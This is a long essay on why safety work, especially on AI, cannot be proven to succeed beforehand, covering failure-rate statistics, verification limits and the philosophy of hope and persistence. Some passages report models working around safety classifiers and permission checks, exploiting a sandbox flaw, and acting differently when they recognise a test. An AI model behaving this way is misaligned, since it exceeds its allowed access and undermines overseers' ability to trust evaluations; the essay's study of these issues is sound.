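# How to Stay Committed to Safety Work That Cannot Be Shown to Succeed in Advance

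## Why safety work cannot be shown to succeed in advance

Safety work is research, engineering or regulation meant to prevent serious harm from a technology. Examples include crash tests for cars, duplicate control computers in airliners, the licensing of nuclear reactors, and the methods AI companies use to try to keep their models from helping to make weapons or deceiving users. Some of this work gives quick and clear results. An engineer can check whether a seat belt holds by crashing a car into a wall. But much of it targets failures that are very rare or have never happened, and nobody can run a test that would settle whether it prevents them.

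Verifying a safety measure in advance means establishing, before a system goes into real use, that the measure will prevent the harm it targets. When this is impossible, researchers, funders and regulators have to continue for years without knowing whether the work will do any good, and often they cannot find out afterwards either. To do so they need commitment, a settled disposition to keep doing something through setbacks without reopening the decision each time. Commitment differs from confidence, which philosophers measure as credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone can work steadily on a method with a credence of only 0.1 that it will succeed.

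Four obstacles make it hard to resolve doubts about safety work by running more tests, as a person ordinarily would. Dangerous failures are too rare to show up in tests, the tested system differs from the one that matters, a general method of proof is mathematically impossible, and successful prevention is hard to tell from luck.

### Rare failures

Suppose a system fails with the same small probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can ask how large p could be before that record becomes surprising, which by convention means that its chance was below 5%. The largest such p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In *Probability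 of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised doctors to remember this bound whenever the literature reports a complication rate of zero.

Ten thousand clean tests of an AI model leave open a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone cannot establish that. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts test results into operational risk by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability to get the expected number of failures. At 100 million uses a day, the upper limit is 30,000 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take 300 million clean tests.

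Aviation engineers faced this problem well before AI developers did. Some flight-critical equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considered a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A single unit that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that budgets rarely allow for more than ten.

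Butler and Finelli also checked the obvious shortcuts. One is to measure how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs, and extrapolate the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. From that trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target, and that testers would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to cause a failure. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.) Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote, since they are not expected to all fail at once. The reliability calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates.

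Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They reviewed the paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that its basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but it was now uncertain whether the simulator was faithful and whether the software that marks each answer right or wrong could be trusted. Some requirements had also tightened. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and the one for the EPR, a newer reactor proposed for Britain, needed 10⁻⁹.

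Littlewood and Strigini also complained that other writers had wrongly credited them with proposing a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. How much anyone can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean red-team result should shift beliefs about an AI model. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to see whether it misbehaves. Kaur, who works for a security vendor, compared the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output at some suspected rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set, and a suspected rate of 1 in 100, a clean result divides the odds on the worse hypothesis by about 14. At 1 in 1,000, the same result divides those odds by only about 1.3, where 1 would mean no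 evidence at all. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds once the suspected rate falls below roughly 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur compared eight existing test suites with this limit and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

These calculations all assume that trials are independent and drawn from the same conditions as real use. That is optimistic for chatbots, because attackers search for prompts that work, and once one attacker finds such a prompt, others can copy it.

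### When the test is not the real thing

A bigger test would help with rare failures, at least in principle, but not with the second difficulty. The system being tested may differ from the one in use, or may behave differently during the test.

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contrasts testing the safety of AI with testing the safety of cars. A test crash shows fairly well what happens in a real crash. Steering faults tend to turn up on quiet roads, and the worst outcome is usually a handful of accidents followed by a recall. He gives four reasons why apparent success at making AI safe, unlike success with cars, could be misleading, and names each after a story.

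The "Lance Armstrong problem" is that training meant to make a model less deceptive might only make it better at deceiving, and developers would see fewer incidents either way. It is named after the cyclist who passed for clean while running an elaborate doping programme. The "King Lear problem" is that nobody can run a clean trial of how AI systems would act if they no longer depended on human approval. Lear's elder daughters flattered him while he was deciding who would inherit and turned on him once he had given the kingdom away. The "lab mice problem" is that researchers have to study weak systems to learn about strong ones, as if they were studying human medicine on mice alone. The "first contact problem" is that systems far beyond human ability might coordinate, manipulate or reason in ways that no earlier system prepared anyone for.

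Karnofsky expected the third of these to be temporary, and it has partly passed. When he wrote, hardly any model seemed to deceive or evade its supervisors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, then the company's most capable model, describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic found that the workarounds served the user's task and no goal of the model's own. It still raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Researchers now have real cases to study, but these are scarce. The workarounds appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If the true rate were exactly 0.01%, 10,000 independent tests would still have a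 37% chance of finding none.

The Armstrong and Lear problems both get much worse if a model can tell a test from real use. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and today's models have it to some degree. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for it in six models whose internals can be inspected. They recorded each model's internal activity on pairs of prompts that differed in whether they announced a real user or an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in activity into a single direction. That direction also separated ordinary conversations from benchmark questions in every model, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

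A second AI system read the models' answers and found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of them. The internal signal for a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested, so a monitor who reads only the written reasoning could miss most of that signal. However, benchmark questions differ from casual chat in style as well as purpose, so an internal direction that separates the two is not enough to show that a model believes it is being tested.

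It matters more whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and findings on this conflict. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described an experiment on transcripts of a model's reasoning. When his team removed reasoning that the model was being tested, covert misbehaviour rose. When they added such reasoning to transcripts that lacked it, misbehaviour fell. The effect was only partial, and he could not fully explain why. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering a model's internal sense of being tested changed how readily it complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when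 reasoning models state that they are being tested, the statement has little effect on what they do. Both sets of results could hold if it is the unspoken recognition that changes behaviour, or if models differ. Nobody can yet say in general how much recognition distorts test results.

Evaluators have begun to discount their own results. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on its model Claude Haiku 4.5, which withheld the full results of a test suite on blackmail and similar misconduct because the model's output so often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue any alignment assessment of a frontier model for the same reason. Anthropic also reported that such remarks were significantly more frequent in its later model Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

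One partial remedy is to adjust a model's internal activity until it behaves during a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises work in which Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to behave differently under test. The method requires access to the model's internals, and Hua's team knew what to look for because they had created the difference themselves.

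### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even if testing cannot show in advance that safety work will succeed, a proof might. Programmers prove properties of some programs, and a proof covers every input, including rare ones. Two papers from 2026 describe the limits of this approach.

Both build on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this result to safety. For any puzzle, one can write a program that tries to solve it and performs a forbidden action only if it succeeds. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a method that could certify every safe program would also detect every unsolvable puzzle, which Turing's result rules out. One of the paper's example programs searches the even numbers above 2 for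 one that is not the sum of two primes. It passes all tests of up to a million steps, but whether it is safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open in November 2026.

Anyone who watches an unsafe program for long enough will see a violation, but no finite record of good behaviour can show that a violation will never occur. So no sound method of certification covers all the safe programs.

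In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers systems that can carry out any computation and rewrite themselves. He proves that no algorithm can certify the safety of all such systems while being infallible, complete and fast enough to use. He also proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will remain safe after it next modifies itself. Appointing a second AI as supervisor does not help, because any supervisor able to audit a fully general system would be just as hard to certify.

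The theorems rule out a method that can verify the safety of all programs, but a method that fails on some programs may still work on the one somebody wants to use. For example, a short proof can show that a program that prints a greeting and stops is safe. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a single fixed, finite system may still be verifiable at a single moment, though the check can take impractically long. Pérez-Acle adds that his theorems concern the worst case and do not give a probability of harm. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the problems came from programs built to defeat the checker, not from typical ones. Developers can also make programs easier to check by giving up some generality or by accepting only programs that come with a proof of their safety. These theorems alone do not establish some critics' view that alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient for safety.

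According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers could escape the older undecidability results by building AI only as finite machines guaranteed to halt, because such machines can in principle be checked exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which states that no procedure can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. On this view, developers can check one finite machine, but they cannot use that check to guarantee the safety of whatever finite machine the system turns itself into next.

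Both sides can be right, because the proposal to build halting machines still works for a system that its developers freeze or recheck after every change, while the reply applies to systems that modify themselves freely. The time that checking takes is a more pressing problem for the proposal. Pérez-Acle shows that a time limit makes every such rule checkable, but that an always-correct checker must, for some programs, run for essentially the whole limit.

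A proof also covers only the property someone wrote down, under the assumptions they made. It is easy to state formally that a program never calls a particular function, but not that a system never helps a user do serious harm. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini regretted that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false in practice.

Of the four obstacles, this one gives the least reason to doubt any particular safety measure, but it rules out a universal certificate that would remove the doubt.

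### Prevention leaves little trace

One might hope that experience will settle the question once a measure is in place. It does so very slowly. Suppose a regulator thinks a new measure has a 50% chance of working. If it works, the yearly risk of a serious accident is 1%; if it does not, the risk is 5%. A year passes without an accident. The chance of a quiet year was 99% on the first supposition and 95% on the second, so by Bayes' rule the regulator's credence that the measure works should become

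0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

A year of success has raised the probability by one percentage point. Ten such years in a row would bring it to about 0.60, and it would take 54 to reach 0.9.

An accident changes the credence far more than a quiet year does. A single accident in the first year would lower it from 0.5 to about 0.17, because accidents are five times as likely if the measure is useless. It would take about 39 quiet years to offset that one accident. Raising the credence to 0.9 would take 54 years without an accident, and even if the measure works exactly as intended, a risk of 1% a year gives a 42% chance of at least one accident in that time.

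Most real cases are harder to judge than this example, which assumes that everyone agrees on the two risk figures, that conditions stay the same for decades, and that only one measure is used. In practice, several measures operate at once while the technology changes, and a decade without harm could be due to any of them or to none. If the harm has never occurred, there is also no record from which to estimate its yearly risk.

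### What partial evidence can still show

Test evidence is still useful, and small tests work well for common failures. By Kaur's figures, a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure. The 3/n rule gives about the same number of prompts, since 3 divided by 0.01 is 300. A single reproducible failure also settles whether the model is capable of that failure, which no number of clean results can do.

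Better tests can sometimes replace more tests. The more likely an unsafe system is to fail a test, the more informative a clean result is. Kaur imagines an attack that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One clean result from it cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. These figures are hypothetical, and measuring the real ones requires models already known to be unsafe. Karnofsky favours training some on purpose, so that researchers can study early forms of deception while the stakes are low. It is uncertain how closely a model made deceptive in the laboratory resembles one that became so by accident, and therefore how well tests calibrated on the first kind would detect the second.

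Engineers in older fields have learned to make more limited claims. Bishop observes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but cannot show that it is low enough for uses such as flight control. Littlewood and Strigini had argued that society could then decline to use the system, or openly accept it with limited confidence, perhaps under looser requirements at first. Either way, the choice is a political one about acceptable risk, and engineers need not overstate the evidence to justify it. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can set out which of its claims rest on evidence and which on judgement.

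Civil aviation suggests that safety work can be effective without being proven so in advance. Nobody demonstrated the one-in-a-billion figure before the aircraft flew, but Strigini (2025) remarks that scheduled air transport has been remarkably safe. That record took decades and a vast number of flights to establish, and the industry could survive and investigate each crash along the way. People working to prevent a catastrophe that must not happen even once cannot rely on gathering evidence this way.

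Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers reacted to the limits on what they could demonstrate. Some rejected probabilities for software altogether, as a waste of resources and a temptation to fool oneself. Others took comfort in the idea that certifying aircraft without demonstrating the required reliability must be acceptable, since nobody can demonstrate it. Both reactions spare people from having to keep working while uncertain, so the limits on knowledge also become a problem of motivation. Most skilled workers can see the results of their work, as when a surgeon's patient recovers or a programmer's program runs. But people who work on prevention see an uneventful year if they succeed, and nearly always see one if their work was useless. They can continue useless work in good conscience, or give up good work because they see no sign that it matters. In the example of the regulator,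 reaching a credence of 0.9 takes longer than a working life.

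## Hope as a rational basis for persisting

People who do safety work cannot wait for proof that it will succeed, so they need another reason to carry on. Many of them would say they hope the work succeeds. Most philosophers who now write about hope distinguish it from optimism, and several argue that a person can hope for something very unlikely without ignoring or misjudging the odds.

Suppose that a researcher is developing a method to detect when an AI model is deceiving its users, and that her honest reading of the evidence gives it a 5% chance of ever working. In *Hopeful Pessimism*, the philosopher Chignell distinguishes optimism from hope by the probability each requires. Optimists think the good outcome is more likely than not (a credence above 0.5), while people who hope for it need only a credence above zero. The researcher can therefore hope that her method will work without changing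 her estimate, though she couldn't be optimistic about it without contradicting her own evidence.

### The standard account and two objections

Most discussions of hope start from the standard account, which treats it as a combination of desire and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) describes two versions from the 1960s. J. P. Day held that a person hopes that something is so if she wishes it and thinks it has some degree of probability, "however small". R. S. Downie required that she desire the outcome and that it be physically possible, which includes improbable outcomes but excludes certain ones. On the standard account, then, someone hopes for an outcome when she wants it and her credence in it is strictly between 0 and 1.

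By this definition, the researcher hopes that her method will work. So does a colleague who wants the same thing and also puts the chance at 5%, but has given up. Ariel Meirav based an objection on this kind of case, which Milona quotes in *Finding Hope*. A man comes home with a lottery ticket, full of hope. His wife wants the money just as much and agrees that the chance of winning is one in a hundred thousand, but she has no hope of winning. The standard account implies that either both hope or neither does.

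Philip Pettit and Cheshire Calhoun object that the account also fails to explain why hope can keep people going when the odds are poor. Adrienne Martin illustrates the problem with two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who join an early drug trial knowing it has less than a 1% chance of curing them. They want a cure equally badly. Alan dwells on how poor his chances are and says he enrolled mainly to help future patients. Bess says the small chance keeps her going. Both hope in the standard sense, but only Bess draws strength from it.

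### What else hope might involve

Meirav's own solution is that hopeful people also see what they can't control, such as nature, fate or other people, as working in their favour. But people can hope without seeing things this way. Milona describes someone who hopes a thoroughly corrupt political system will somehow produce a good result, while regarding everyone in it as an obstacle. Martin gives the reverse case of a jobseeker who despairs even though her family and several social programmes support her.

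Other philosophers think the missing element is imagination. Bovens (2021), in *Hope*, argues that hoping also involves mental imagery of what it would be like if the desired thing happened. Such imagery keeps a person focused on her goal and tends to lead her to work out how to reach it. A researcher who pictures her detector in daily use may realise that it would have to work on models whose internals she cannot inspect, and change the design. However, people in despair also picture what they want, so imagery does not distinguish hope from despair. Wanting something may also partly consist of picturing it, in which case the imagery adds nothing to the desire.

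Rioux's *Hope* explains Calhoun's proposal that people act on a general and mostly unreflective sense of their future, as well as on their beliefs and desires. If the researcher's sense of her future includes failure, today's work feels wasted even though she judges it worth doing, whereas a sense that she will succeed makes it easier to do what she already thinks she should. This would explain how hope motivates people who have not changed their estimate of the odds. Rioux doubts, however, that proposals of this kind identify anything beyond strong desire. Bess may imagine and attend to different things from Alan simply because she wants the cure more. Calhoun's account is also awkward for the researcher, who would have to live with a picture of the future that she thinks is 95% likely to be wrong.

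Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, treats hope as a decision about how to act and compares it with precaution. A builder quotes $100,000 for a renovation, and the owner plans as if it will cost $110,000. She need not believe the higher figure, but she uses it because an overrun would hurt. She keeps to it even when the price of materials falls, so that her plans do not change with every piece of news. Similarly, a hopeful person acts as if the outcome she wants will happen, or has a good chance of happening, because she would lose heart if she acted on her real estimate. Pettit calls this "cognitive resolve". It also protects people whose confidence is higher but rises and falls with the evidence.

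Martin replies that hopeful people do not usually describe themselves as acting as if the odds were better than they are. They accept the odds and consider them good enough to try. Milona objects that Pettit has confused hoping with deciding what to do about a hope. A woman who has hoped for years to perform on Broadway may stop trying for her family's sake and still hope just as much.

In safety work, hope and precaution can require opposite assumptions about the same event. On Pettit's account, a hopeful researcher acts as if her detector for deceptive models will work, while a cautious employer plans as if it will miss one. Both can be right if they apply their assumptions to different decisions. The researcher can assume success when deciding whether to run the next experiment, but not when advising the company on whether to release a model that only her detector has checked.

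Martin's own account handles this more easily. On her view, a hopeful person treats the probability as good enough to permit certain activities, such as planning for the outcome and daydreaming about it, and treats her desire as a reason to engage in them. A probability can be good enough for one activity but not for another. A 5% chance of success may justify another year of research but be nowhere near enough to justify a release. Critics answer that many hopes involve no such judgement. Bovens described a spectator at a car race who hopes to see a crash and is ashamed of it, and Milona and Katie Stockdale mention people who hope to get back together with an abusive former partner. These are good counterexamples to a definition of all hope, but they matter less to someone choosing which hopes to rely on, since she would not rely on one she rejects.

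In *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making*, Chignell argues that hope and despair differ in what a person pays attention to. Two people may agree that an outcome is possible but very improbable. The hopeful one tends to focus on the fact that it could happen, and the despairing one on the odds against it. This fits the lottery couple and the cancer patients, and no one in either pair has to misjudge anything. But Chignell concedes that the longer the odds are, the harder it is to stay focused on the possibility.

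Milona thinks that hope needs only a desire for an outcome and a belief that it is possible, provided the belief directly shapes the desire. In despair, that belief no longer shapes the desire, and a belief that the outcome will not happen may shape it instead. Rioux replies that people can despair of something while undecided about whether it will happen.

This dispute is unresolved, but none of the proposals requires a hopeful person to think success is more likely than a despairing person does. The case for hope over optimism depends on this point. Whether hoping can be a mistake when the odds are bad enough remains an open question.

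### How likely must the outcome be?

Moellendorf (2020), in *Hope and Reasons*, argues that hope needs more than a bare possibility of success to be reasonable. For example, Angela Merkel could become president of the United States only if the constitution, which reserves the office for natural-born citizens, were amended. An amendment for her sake is so unlikely that hoping for her presidency seems unreasonable. Moellendorf doesn't specify a minimum probability, and thinks that it varies with what a person gives up by hoping. A patient with little to lose may hope for a cure even when it is very unlikely. Political campaigners need better evidence if their hope of victory encourages a strategy that could end in a crushing defeat.

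According to Milona, Stockdale took a stricter view in 2017, holding that hope for an extremely unlikely outcome is irrational for that reason alone. Milona and Stockdale later proposed that the strength of a hope should fit the odds, as the strength of a fear should fit the danger. Rioux explains that by this standard Bess's hope is "overblown", even though she knows her exact chances and the hope does her good.

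Martin disagrees. He thinks that once Bess has estimated the probability correctly, the only remaining question is whether dwelling on the possibility serves her ends. Bess may need her hope to hold her life together, while Alan may need to spend his energy preparing for death. So for Martin, practical reasons have priority, within limits set by the evidence. Miriam Schleiffer McCormick holds that theoretical and practical reasons contribute equally and that nobody can fully separate them. On either view, a hope that rests on an inflated estimate is defective, even if it is useful.

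Martin's position on a minimum probability seems better. When a hope for something very unlikely looks foolish, it is usually because of what the hope displaces. Moellendorf himself mentions a dying woman who fantasises about recovery and never settles her estate, and an activist who rejects modest reforms for the sake of a much less likely transformation. If the minimum depends on what a hope displaces, it is hard to distinguish from a practical judgement about whether the hope is worth having. A 5% chance is then neither too low nor high enough in itself, and the researcher has to compare her project with the alternatives.

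Moellendorf gives a numerical example of how hope can help with such a choice. Action A has a benefit of 100, an opportunity cost of 20 and a 0.3 chance of success. Action B has a benefit of 20, an opportunity cost of 2 and a 0.7 chance of success. He subtracts the cost from the benefit and multiplies the result by the probability, which gives 80 × 0.3 = 24 for A and 18 × 0.7 = 12.6 for B. Action A is therefore the rational choice, but its higher cost and lower chance of success might deter someone, and hope could give her the courage to choose it.

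However, this calculation subtracts the cost only if the action succeeds, whereas researchers normally incur a project's cost whether or not it succeeds. If the cost is always subtracted, A is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 and B is worth 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12, so the person who shrinks from A is right, and hope would lead her to the worse option. Moellendorf's general point still holds, since people do sometimes lack the nerve for a good bet. But hope doesn't change a bet's expected value, so someone who relies on hope should calculate that value first.

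Bovens similarly argues that hope can correct excessive caution. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, an average gain of $50. The colleague refused a single toss but said he would accept a hundred, after which the chance of an overall loss is below 1 in 2,000. Bovens thinks that people who can afford the loss should accept even the single toss, and that hope helps them do so by drawing their attention to the possible gain. When the bet is bad, fear helps them refuse it by drawing their attention to the possible loss. The argument from repetition applies better to a funder with a hundred projects than to a researcher, who may have time for only a handful of long ones.

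Moellendorf concludes that hope, even when useful, is permitted but almost never required. The exception is a person who would otherwise fail to do what is rational, and even she needs hope only to correct another fault. He also puts the burden of proof on a hope's critics, partly because hope can unite people in an effort to which each contributes very little. Applying the same rule to safety claims would be dangerous. A team may hope that its safety measure works until someone shows that success is too unlikely, but it should not claim that the measure works until it has evidence.

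### Kant's argument from demoralisation

Immanuel Kant's reason for hope applies even to people who think their efforts will change almost nothing. He ranked "What may I hope?" with "What can I know?" and "What should I do?" as the questions that drove his philosophy. In the 1780s he wrote rather confidently about historical progress. Chignell finds that Kant distinguished more carefully between hoping for a better world and expecting one by the early 1790s, when Prussia's king was imposing censorship and France was going through the Terror.

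Kant saw that people lose heart when doing their duty seems to achieve nothing, though he did not think that an action's results determine whether it is a duty. His example was a righteous atheist "like Spinoza", who wants no reward for acting well and sees honest and dishonest people alike suffer and die. Kant thought that even this man could not keep up his resolve without accepting that God exists.

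Chignell reconstructs the reasoning and adapts it to a secular case. A consumer thinks it wrong to buy factory-farmed chicken. She knows that suppliers order in such large lots that her own purchases almost certainly make no difference to any animal. Her moral reasons do not depend on making a difference, but her willpower may. In outline, her argument runs as follows:

1. I ought to abstain, whether or not it makes a difference.
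2. If I could not seriously hope to make a significant difference, I would become discouraged.
3. Discouragement would wear down my resolve until I stopped abstaining, although I would still think it right.
4. That would be morally bad.
5. So there is a moral advantage in being able to hope that I will make a significant difference.
6. A hope serious enough to organise my life around requires a firm commitment to the view that the outcome is really possible, given the people and forces that exist in the world.
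7. So there is a moral advantage in being able to hold that view.

The central psychological step in the argument is from discouragement to loss of resolve. Chignell calls each of these demoralisation, and calls the two together despair. This report uses "demoralised" for someone who has lost the will to do what she still thinks is right, because it seems to make no difference. This is weakness of will, since the consumer has not changed her mind about her duty.

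Steps 2 and 3 are psychological claims that are not true of everyone. Chignell allows that some "moral pillars" can continue with very little hope, and that studies of consumers and activists would be needed to establish how people react to feeling ineffective. The first step also needs care when the argument is applied to safety work. A nuclear inspector has a duty to inspect, but a researcher who could have chosen another career may have only a good reason to continue. For her, the argument shows that hope is useful but carries less moral weight.

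According to *Kant on Hope's Value and Misanthropy* (Yuen, 2024), Kant held that it is irrational to hope for an end without doing what one can to bring it about, so hope does not excuse inaction. Kant also thought that people who recognise a duty to future generations, and repeatedly see others violate it, are liable to come to hate humanity and withdraw from it. Hope for moral progress protects them from this. Similarly, in a field where some people take precautions and their competitors do not, an engineer whose own project is going well may still lose heart because others ignore its results.

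### Does the need for resolve justify belief?

Kant held that a moral need can justify going beyond hope to *Glaube*, a German word that covers both belief and faith. Chignell (2023), in *Demoralization and Hope*, describes *Glaube* as a voluntary commitment to treat something as true for moral or practical reasons. Unlike ordinary belief, it does not require sufficient evidence, but it is permissible only where the evidence does not settle the matter either way. Kant thought that only God could make a just world possible and that nobody could prove or disprove God's existence, so he concluded that people may have *Glaube* in God.

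The secular argument needs something else to explain how one consumer could make a difference. Her purchase might be the one that triggers an order for thousands more chickens, but the chance is so tiny that few people could stay focused on it. Her choice might cause many others to follow her, but unless she is famous, she has good evidence that it won't. Chignell therefore proposes a weaker connection: if she abstains for good reasons, that is strong evidence that many other people will abstain for the same reasons, somewhere and at some time. He thinks the available evidence doesn't settle whether this is so, and that she may therefore accept it as *Glaube*.

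Allen Wood, another Kant scholar, compares this kind of reasoning to taking a bribe to believe that seven is not a prime number, because a benefit, even a moral one, is no reason to think that something is true. Chignell answers that *Glaube* is not ordinary belief, that it is not permitted where there is persuasive evidence either way, and that people must give it up if it has bad moral results. He adds that its purpose is to sustain someone who already has the right motive, not to make her feel better. This reply defends *Glaube* only by conceding Wood's point about belief, so needing to keep up one's resolve is still no reason to raise one's credence.

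Marcus Willaschek objects to an earlier step, arguing that people can hope for something without believing it possible, as long as they don't believe it impossible. Chignell accepts this for ordinary hopes, and illustrates it with Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes. A mathematical statement that is possibly true is necessarily true, so a mathematician who had to believe the conjecture possible before hoping for it would already be committed to its truth. Chignell maintains that people do need to believe in the possibility of the hopes around which they organise their lives. But mathematicians have spent years on unproved conjectures, which suggests that even a very serious hope can sometimes exist without that belief.

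The proposal about other people's choices is the weakest part of the secular argument. A claim about what people will do somewhere, at some time, is so open-ended that hardly any evidence could count against it, and for the same reason it provides little support. Good news about others also gives the consumer no influence over them, so it may not help if her own lack of influence is what discourages her.

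In safety work, *Glaube* carries a further risk because, as Chignell describes it, it can guide what people assert as well as what they do. If the consumer is wrong about other shoppers, little harm follows. But if a safety team needs to believe its measure works and therefore tells others that it does, a company may release a dangerous system because of that statement. The need for resolve can justify a team in cultivating hope, but it cannot justify anything the team says about whether the system is safe.

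### One researcher with a 5% chance

The researcher with the deception detector can skip the disputed last step of Kant's argument. She has evidence that success is possible, as her 5% estimate implies, so she does not need *Glaube* to support her hope. She also could not have *Glaube* that she will succeed, because her evidence suggests she will probably fail. Hope is the only one of these attitudes that is both available to her and useful.

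She should first check that the project is worth doing. If she gives up the same amount whether or not it succeeds, a 5% chance is enough only when success would be worth at least 20 times what she gives up. If she could instead join a project that demands as much of her and has a 20% chance, success in her own would have to be worth more than four times as much as success in the other. Nobody can measure the value of a prevented catastrophe precisely, so she can't decide by these ratios alone, but they show how valuable she would have to believe success is. If the project fails the comparison, hope will only prolong her work on it.

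If it passes, hope can help her act on that judgement on bad days. Chignell requires a serious hope to include some idea of how the outcome could come about, so she can check hers by trying to describe a route from her present results to a working detector. If she cannot, she has reason to doubt the 5% as well as the hope. A clear route also gives her nearer things to hope for, such as an experiment that separates two explanations of a puzzling result. She does not have to feel cheerful about a project that will probably fail. Milona observes that a deep hope can coexist with sadness about how distant the goal is, and that it can stay in the background for long periods and give rise to more realistic everyday hopes.

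She does have to watch for wishful thinking. Bovens suggests two reasons why hope encourages it. Vivid images of success can blur the line between fantasy and fact. People also learn that hope sometimes improves their chances, as when someone jumps a creek, and apply the lesson to things that hope cannot affect, such as the weather. In her research, persistence may help her find a better detector, but it cannot change whether deceptive models leave any signal to find. Bovens also warns that people who hope a mark on their skin is harmless may put off having it checked. A hopeful research team might likewise put off the one test that could show its method is useless. It is safest for her to commit to that test in advance and to use the 5% figure, whatever her mood, in every report and decision that other people rely on.

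Hope lets the researcher commit herself seriously without deceiving herself. Rioux argues more generally that a person can seriously decide to pursue a difficult goal while hoping, rather than believing, that they will succeed. Hope is not her only option, and the Stoics and Albert Camus thought that people live better without it. Since people can hope at any credence above zero, she could also go on hoping as her estimate of success fell from 5% to 0.1%. Hope may keep her working through a run of bad results, but she needs another way to judge how much those results should change her mind.

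## How to respond to evidence that the work will fail

Suppose the researcher who gives her deception detector a 5% chance of working runs four experiments and all of them fail. No single failure proves that the detector is impossible, but each is 1.5 times as likely if the approach is hopeless as if it will eventually work. Her odds of success start at 1 to 19, and each failure divides them by 1.5, so her estimate should fall to 3.4% after the first failure, and then to 2.3%, 1.5% and 1.0%.

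The usual rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. For each option, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the option with the highest total. So the researcher should leave her project as soon as another one scores higher. Morton and Paul (2019) point out in *Grit* that people who always follow this rule will rarely finish anything long and difficult, because almost every such project looks unpromising at some point.

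Philosophers have defended three ways a person can rationally carry on through a period when the evidence suggests her work will fail. She can require stronger evidence before lowering her confidence, lower her confidence but give more weight to the best outcome, or commit herself before the evidence arrives.

### Requiring stronger evidence

Grit is the capacity to persevere with a long, difficult project despite evidence that it may fail. Morton and Paul argue that willpower explains only part of it. A novelist who gives up after a string of rejections has usually concluded that she will not succeed, rather than yielded to temptation. The rejections are real evidence for that conclusion. Most successful novelists received many, but so did far more writers who never succeeded.

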